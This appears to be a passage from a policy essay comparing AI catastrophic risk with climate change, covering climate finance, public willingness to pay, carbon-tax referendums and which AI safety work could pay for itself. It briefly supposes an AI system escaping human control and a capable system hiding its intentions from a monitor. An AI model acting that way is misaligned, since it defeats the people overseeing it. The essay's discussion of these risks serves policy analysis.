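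*Notes from the other existential risk* also cites China as a reason for some hope. Campaigners long saw the country as wrecking climate talks, and it now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels. But China can sell solar panels at a profit. AI developers will have no such incentive to make their systems safer if safer AI earns them less than less safe AI.

Preventing a harm is worth more when the harm is near, because it is discounted less, but there is also less time for the spending to have an effect. Solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as in 2023, when Second Thoughts compared the two risks, and engineers had almost half a century to bring the price down. If dangerous AI is five years away, a research programme that needs fifteen will finish too late. A short deadline favours measures that work quickly, such as testing models or withholding them.

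Those measures could make people give up or wait for benefits that AI may bring. The climate campaigner points out that nobody ever claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer. Fossil fuels did make people much richer, but customers wanted only the energy, which wind and solar power could supply without the carbon. The abilities that make an AI system useful may also make it dangerous. Second Thoughts argues that safe AI will probably never be cheaper than unsafe AI, and that controls on nuclear weapons may be a closer comparison in this respect. It also predicts that AI safety will cost a trivial amount compared with the many trillions needed to rebuild the world's energy system. That is plausible for research and testing, but a long slowdown could cost far more.

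*AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'* (The Star, 2023) reports Geoffrey Hinton's view that AI might be more urgent than climate change but harder to act on. With climate change, he said, "you just stop burning carbon", while for AI it was not at all clear what to do. But each problem has a crude remedy, since companies could stop building more powerful models just as people could stop burning carbon. Both remedies were very expensive when people first proposed them. Climate policy became easier once clean energy was affordable, and much of the money for AI safety would fund the search for a comparable alternative.

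Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, is more hopeful than Hinton and suspects that both problems suffer more from a lack of political will than from a lack of technical solutions. If so, funding more research would matter less than getting companies to use existing techniques. But the British AI Security Institute's letter of November 2026 casts doubt on whether those techniques will be enough.

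Some climate money goes to adaptation, such as sea walls, which limits the damage from warming but doesn't prevent it. Campaigners treated this as surrender for years, and Al Gore called it a kind of laziness in 1992, before he changed his mind. *Notes from the other existential risk* warns AI safety advocates against the same mistake. It quotes researchers at GovAI who argue that controlling what companies build becomes less feasible as more of them can build it, so societies should also prepare for the effects. Better computer security in hospitals, for example, would be worth having whether an attack came from an AI agent or a criminal gang, though it would do little against an AI system that nobody could stop.

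The strongest argument for taking AI at least as seriously as climate change is that AI's worst outcome would be permanent. Carbon dioxide also stays in the air for centuries and lost species don't return, but according to Second Thoughts, there is no plausible way for warming to kill everyone. Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at about 1 in 1,000 over the following century, a hundredth of his figure for AI.

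Harm from warming also grows gradually, so a policy that falls short of its target still does some good. An AI system either permanently escapes human control or it doesn't, so a safety programme that nearly prevented this might have achieved nothing. Because nobody knows where the threshold for losing control is, partial progress can still lower the odds of crossing it, but it can't offer the steady, visible results that keep people paying for climate policy.

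### Does the comparison persuade people?

Even if the comparison with climate change is sound, it may be a bad way to win support for spending on AI risk. YouGov's 2025 poll on the causes of human extinction showed that climate change divides Americans by party. Campaigners who link AI to climate change could lose Republicans who distrust climate policy, and some Democrats might feel that AI was taking attention from a more certain danger.

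Bregman says that AI denial is now a problem on the left, as climate denial was on the right. That may be true of the writers and academics he criticises, but it describes voters poorly, because Democrats are now more concerned about AI than Republicans are.

People can see climate change in heatwaves and floods, while the worst harms that researchers fear from AI have not happened. This makes warnings about AI easier to dismiss, though visible harm may prompt less action than campaigners hope. *Notes from the other existential risk* lists Hurricane Sandy in 2012, Pakistan's floods in 2022 and the European heatwaves of 2026 as disasters that did not lead to action in proportion to the problem.

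The analogy can also support opposite advice. In 2023, Second Thoughts looked at the history of climate policy and concluded that people still had time to prepare for the most serious AI risks and should patiently build organisations. Three years later, Bregman looked at much the same history and concluded that time was short. AI had advanced a great deal in between, but the conclusions differ because they rest on different beliefs about AI, and the climate record could not show which beliefs were right.

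One survey provides some evidence on how people react when a campaigner compares AI with other dangers. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans from an opt-in panel whether they agreed with the statement and why. It then sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed into categories that could overlap.

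| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
| --- | --- |
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| People will control AI | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 3% |

Many of those with other priorities named climate change, which the statement had not mentioned. "I think climate change is a closer problem," one wrote. Younger people raised other priorities more often than older ones (43% versus 28%), with the dividing line at about age 30. Rethink Priorities found this age difference by looking for differences after the fact and wanted a larger study to confirm it.

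These answers fit the idea that some people accept the danger but rank it low. But only about 11% of the whole sample rejected the statement and gave other priorities as a reason, and not all of them accepted that AI could cause extinction. The statement also called AI a "global priority" alongside other risks, which encouraged people to rank them. Someone who thinks AI is less serious than nuclear war might still support spending on it. Rethink Priorities warned that such comparisons could provoke a backlash, but could not tell from its data whether they had. People may also have come up with their reasons only after deciding they disagreed.

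Several respondents put climate change first because they thought it would do damage sooner. The article in Resources argues for insurance on the opposite assumption, that AI could cause a catastrophe within the next several years while the greatest risks from warming are decades away. Comparing AI to climate change would probably not persuade these respondents, because they disagree with the article about which danger will come sooner.

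## What did it take to turn concern about climate change into money?

Climate change is the best-documented case of the world eventually spending large sums on a long-term danger. Concern came long before most of the money. Investment grew rapidly once clean technology was cheap enough to sell, so it is hard to say how much people invest purely to avoid harm.

### Two trillion dollars a year

*Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes et al., 2026) puts world investment in cutting emissions and adapting to warming at $2.008 trillion in 2024, twice the 2019 figure. Its early estimate for 2025 is about $2.06 trillion. The report comes from the Climate Policy Initiative, a research group that tracks these flows. Some categories in the table overlap.

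| Part of the 2024 total | Amount | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy, transport and buildings | $1,815 billion | 90% |
| Purchases by households | $332 billion | 17% |
| Grants | $134 billion | 7% |
| Adaptation to warming | $64 billion | 3% |
| Public loans on easy terms | $51 billion | 3% |

Private money made up 62% of the total across 2023 and 2024. Most of it came from banks and companies that expected a profit. Households spent their share largely on electric cars and small solar installations, which also save them money on fuel and electricity.

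Grants are the closest thing in these figures to money paid purely to avoid harm, since nobody has to repay them. Grants and the cheap public loans together make up about 9% of the total. That share is only a rough guide, because some grants help pay for equipment that would have made a profit anyway, and some private investments make a profit only because governments subsidise them.

The researchers also count the full cost of each investment. If an electric car costs $40,000 and a similar petrol car costs $35,000, all $40,000 counts as climate finance, though the buyer paid only $5,000 extra to avoid emissions. By the same method, the whole cost of building an AI model with good safeguards would count as safety spending.

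World climate finance is about 1,000 times the roughly $1.9 billion that charities and the British and American institutes expected to spend on preventing AI catastrophe in 2026, but climate grants are only about 70 times that amount.

Climate funding is scarcest where cutting emissions or protecting people earns little. In 2024, industry received $29 billion, although it is one of the largest sources of emissions, and the least developed countries received $36 billion. Down To Earth reports that private investors still mostly choose projects that can repay them over places with the greatest need. Poor countries rely heavily on grants. Those grants are at risk because total development aid fell by 23.3% in 2025, the largest drop on record, according to NRDC's *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026, Where Do We Stand on International Public* (2026).

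### What people say they would pay

In 2021 and 2022, interviewers for the Gallup World Poll asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. Weighted by population, 69% said yes. Another 6% would give a smaller amount, and 26% would give nothing. People in rich countries were less willing, but even in the richest fifth of countries, an average of 62% said yes.

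If the world's households together earn around $60 trillion a year, which is a rough guess, 1% of income from 69% of them would raise about $400 billion a year. That is about three times what the world gives in climate grants.

People also underestimated each other's willingness to contribute. On average they guessed that 43% of others in their country would give 1%, which is 26 points too low. Adrien Fabre, an economist who studies support for climate policy, told Drilled that he thinks many people keep quiet because they believe their ideas are unfashionable. People who expected more others to contribute were more willing to contribute themselves, so correcting the mistake might raise support. But the survey could not show whether the expectation or the willingness came first, and people may judge others by themselves.

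When researchers gave a separate American sample a real choice about donating to a climate charity, people who said they would give 1% of their income donated 43% more than those who said they would not. This shows only that people who say yes are more generous, not that they would give 1% of their income every month.

American pollsters have asked a more concrete question since 2016. AP-NORC (2025) told people that Congress was going to put a fee on carbon that would raise their household's monthly energy costs by a stated sum. Each person saw one sum, chosen at random.

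| Monthly cost | Support, 2021 | Support, 2024 | Support, 2025 | Oppose, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 | 52% | 45% | 38% | 40% |
| $10 | 35% | 37% | 30% | 42% |
| $20 | 37% | 34% | 29% | 42% |
| $40 | 32% | 29% | 24% | 48% |
| $75 | 27% | 25% | 18% | 53% |
| $100 | 31% | 25% | 22% | 47% |

In 2025, opposition rose by only seven points when the fee went from $1 to $100 a month. The 40% who opposed a $1 fee can hardly have minded the amount, but they may have expected it to rise, doubted that it would work, or disliked climate policy in general. Some of the 22% who accepted $100 a month were probably also expressing an attitude to climate change, without thinking about what $1,200 a year would mean for them. In a Napolitan News Service (2026) poll of 1,000 registered voters, 36% favoured strict rationing of petrol, meat and energy to fight climate change, almost the same as the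 share of adults who would accept a $1 fee.

The Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago (EPIC), which runs the survey with AP-NORC, averages these answers. EPIC's *Public Opinion on Energy & Climate* puts the 2026 average at about $29 a month, the lowest in a decade after adjusting for inflation. An earlier round put it at $40. But most people in 2026 would not support any monthly fee, and almost nobody's answer is near the average, as with the laboratory bids for insurance against a rare loss.

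### What people accept

Voters in Washington State have decided three times whether to put a price on carbon.

| Year | Proposal | Yes | No |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | Tax carbon and cut other taxes by about as much | 41% | 59% |
| 2018 | Charge a fee on carbon and spend the money on clean energy, forests and local communities | 43% | 57% |
| 2024 | Repeal the carbon market that the legislature had created in 2021 | 38% | 62% |

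The first two proposals both started at about $15 a tonne. Burning a gallon of petrol releases roughly 9 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so the charge would have added about 13 cents a gallon, or $11 a month for a household that used 80 gallons. In the 2025 poll, 42% of the Americans who took a side supported a $10 fee. Support in the Washington votes was similar, but the state leans Democratic, so a poll there should have shown more support than the national one. Real campaigns also have opponents, and oil companies spent around $30 million against the 2018 proposal.

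Most voters chose "no" all three times, and people who are unsure about a ballot measure tend to vote for leaving things as they are, so the 2024 result may not reflect a change of heart. The programme had also raised more than $2 billion by then, and the ballot paper included a warning that repeal would reduce funding for transport, clean air and renewable energy. Opponents of a carbon price could therefore no longer campaign only on its cost.

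The French government had been raising a carbon tax on fuel for several years and planned another increase for January 2019. It would have added about 6.5 cents to a litre of diesel, or €6.50 a month for someone who used 100 litres. By comparison, 1% of income for a household earning €3,000 a month would have been €30. The *gilets jaunes* (yellow vests) began blocking roads in November 2018, and the government dropped the increase within three weeks.

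The protesters were angry about more than €6.50. Fuel prices had already gone up, the government had recently cut a tax on wealth, and people in the countryside had no way to avoid driving. Fabre and Thomas Douenne later surveyed French people about a carbon tax that would return all the money to adults in equal payments. Most rejected it. They overestimated their losses and doubted the tax would help the environment. Many opponents dismissed information to the contrary. The same distrust weakened support for pension reform in the experiments by Jacobs and Matthews.

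### Subsidies and hidden costs

In June 2021, Swiss voters narrowly rejected a climate law that would have raised charges on fuel and put a levy on air tickets. Two years later, 59% approved a law that set a target of net zero emissions and offered about 3 billion francs for new heating systems and cleaner industry. The second law contained no new taxes, though taxpayers would still provide the money.

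The United States followed a similar path. A bill to cap emissions and make companies buy permits passed the House in 2009 but failed in the Senate. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 instead offered about $370 billion, mostly in tax credits for clean power, factories and electric cars. Congress paid for it largely through a minimum tax on big companies and lower drug prices for the public health insurance programme, so it added no climate charge to energy bills. Even so, no Republican voted for it, and it passed the Senate only on the vice president's tie-breaking vote.

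Drivers notice a carbon tax every time they buy fuel, but its benefit is a slightly cooler planet decades later. A subsidy makes the benefit easier to see than the cost, because the buyer of an electric car sees $7,500 off the price but not who paid for it. Companies that build battery factories then have a reason to lobby for the policy. In the 2026 poll, 62% of Americans wanted companies to pay a carbon tax, though companies would pass much of it on to their customers. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* (Labow, 2026) reports that 63% in the same poll supported incentives for new renewable energy, including six in ten Republicans. In George Mason University's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), more voters called clean energy a high priority (58%) than global warming (49%).

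In July 2025 a Republican Congress cut the subsidies even though they were popular. The credit for electric cars ended that September, and the credit for home solar panels ended at the end of the year. Congress also gave wind and solar developers a short deadline to start building, but left much of the support for nuclear power and batteries in place. Much of the new factory investment had gone to Republican districts, and 21 House Republicans had asked their leaders to preserve energy credits. Nearly all of the 21 still voted for the repeal, which was part of a much larger bill that cut taxes.

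Subsidies also cost more than a tax for the same cut in emissions. They give money to people who would have bought an electric car anyway, and they give nobody a reason to drive less. But they can make a technology cheaper for later buyers. Germany began guaranteeing high prices for renewable power in 2000 and funded this through a surcharge on electricity. By 2017, a household that used 3,500 kilowatt-hours a year was paying a surcharge of about €240 a year. The surcharge lasted until 2022, and Germans never voted on it in a referendum.

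Ordinary people paid this money for clean energy, much of it while the technology was still expensive. German demand helped manufacturers, many of them Chinese, to expand and cut their costs. According to Abraham and colleagues, the cost of solar power fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2024, and most new large renewable projects are now cheaper than fossil-fuel ones. But the market still depends on policy. Investment in large solar and onshore wind projects fell in 2025, mainly in China, where the government was changing how it priced renewable power.

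### Does extreme weather change minds?

Americans who said they had experienced extreme weather in the past year were 34 percentage points more likely to believe in climate change than those who did not, according to EPIC. But 94% of the sample said they had, which leaves only about 200 people in the other group. People who think climate change is a hoax may also be less likely to describe a hot July as unusual.

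Weather records avoid this problem. In 2012 Patrick Egan and Megan Mullin matched opinion polls with local temperatures and found that a week about 3°F warmer than normal raised Americans' belief in global warming by roughly one percentage point, but the effect soon disappeared. In 2016 David Konisky and colleagues found that storms, floods and other extreme weather raised concern modestly, mostly when the events were recent. A 2019 review of 73 studies by Peter Howe and colleagues found mixed results.

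The effect also seems to depend on what people already believe. Chad Hazlett and Matto Mildenberger compared Californian neighbourhoods at different distances from wildfires. Support for environmental ballot measures rose by five or six percentage points within five kilometres of a fire, but only in Democratic areas, and the increase almost disappeared beyond about 15 kilometres. Fires seem to lead people who already believe in climate change to act on that belief more than they persuade others that it is happening.

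Weather may have a more lasting influence through prices, because people may forget a storm after a few months but pay a higher insurance premium every year. A third of Americans in the 2026 poll said extreme weather had raised their insurance premiums or deductibles.

### Does one worry push out another?

Elke Weber has argued that people have a "finite pool of worry", so growing worry about one danger reduces their worry about others. If she is right, a war or a recession could reduce support for preventing any distant catastrophe.

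The pandemic was a strong test of whether a new worry displaces concern about climate change. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same group of British people in April 2019 and again in June 2020, soon after the first wave of Covid. Their belief in climate change and concern about it had not fallen. Weber herself, with Matthew Sisco and others, then surveyed people in the United States, Italy and China. They found that people who became more worried about Covid did not become less worried about climate change and, if anything, became more worried about it.

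People did post less about climate change on Twitter as the pandemic grew, and Sisco and colleagues suggested that attention is limited even if worry is not. Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen had found a similar pattern in an earlier recession, when Americans searched the internet less for "global warming" in states where unemployment rose. Polls about AI show a similar gap between how concerned people are about it and how much it is on their minds.

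Climate finance kept growing even when attention to climate change fell. It rose by 2% in 2020 and by 30% in 2021, after governments had promised $368 billion for cutting emissions as part of their economic recovery plans. Officials needed projects to spend on, and clean energy companies had some ready. In aid budgets, by contrast, donors moved money towards humanitarian relief after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. A new emergency seems to threaten funding for prevention most when both depend on the same fixed budget.

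### Which AI safety work could pay for itself?

Customers would want some kinds of AI safety work even if there were no risk of catastrophe, much as people buy solar panels to save money on electricity. Other kinds are more like a carbon tax, whose main purpose is to prevent harm.

| Work | Who has another reason to pay |
| --- | --- |
| Making models follow instructions reliably | Customers |
| Monitoring AI agents for unauthorised actions | Businesses that use agents |
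| Protecting models and computer systems from intruders | AI companies, hospitals, banks |
| Finding out how a model reaches its decisions | Developers fixing faults, regulated industries |
| Studying how to control systems far more capable than today's | Almost nobody yet |
| Delaying or withholding a dangerous model | Almost nobody, since sales are lost |

The first four could attract a lot of private money, especially after the break-ins of 2026 gave businesses a reason to fear their own agents. But a company will buy only enough protection to cover its own losses. It has little reason to pay for protection against a failure that would destroy everyone, including its competitors and creditors. A monitoring system good enough to stop an agent from deleting a customer's files might also miss a much more capable system that was hiding its intentions.

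Useful safety work may also lead people to use more AI. Clean power mostly lacks this kind of side effect, because a solar farm can replace a coal plant. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them worried about long-term risks, published a method for training AI systems on human judgements of their behaviour. A later version made language models much better at following instructions and helped make ChatGPT possible. The method made models safer to use, but ChatGPT's success sped up the race to build more powerful ones. Whether such work lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on which effect is larger, and nobody has measured that.

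The items in the last two rows of the table need money from governments or donors, or rules that make companies bear the cost. For research, the climate votes are less discouraging than they look. A $10 billion-a-year programme would cost each American household about $6 a month, and a $1 billion one about 60 cents. Governments rarely fund research through a separate charge on household bills, so voters would probably never be asked to approve the kind of charge that 40% of Americans rejected at $1.

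A slowdown in AI development is closer to the French fuel tax. People would notice if prices rose or a promised medicine came late, but they would have to trust that the benefit was real. Most Americans tell pollsters they want AI development to slow down, but most people worldwide also say they would give 1% of their income to fight global warming. Campaigners could propose putting the cost on companies, where people would notice it less, for example through the tax on AI chips that Jones has suggested. The revenue could pay for things people can see, as it did in Washington State.

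Campaigners for AI safety probably can't count on the kind of hidden support that climate action has. In the 2023 Rethink Priorities poll, Americans tended to overestimate how many others expected extinction from AI, though nobody seems to have asked people how much they think others would pay to prevent it.
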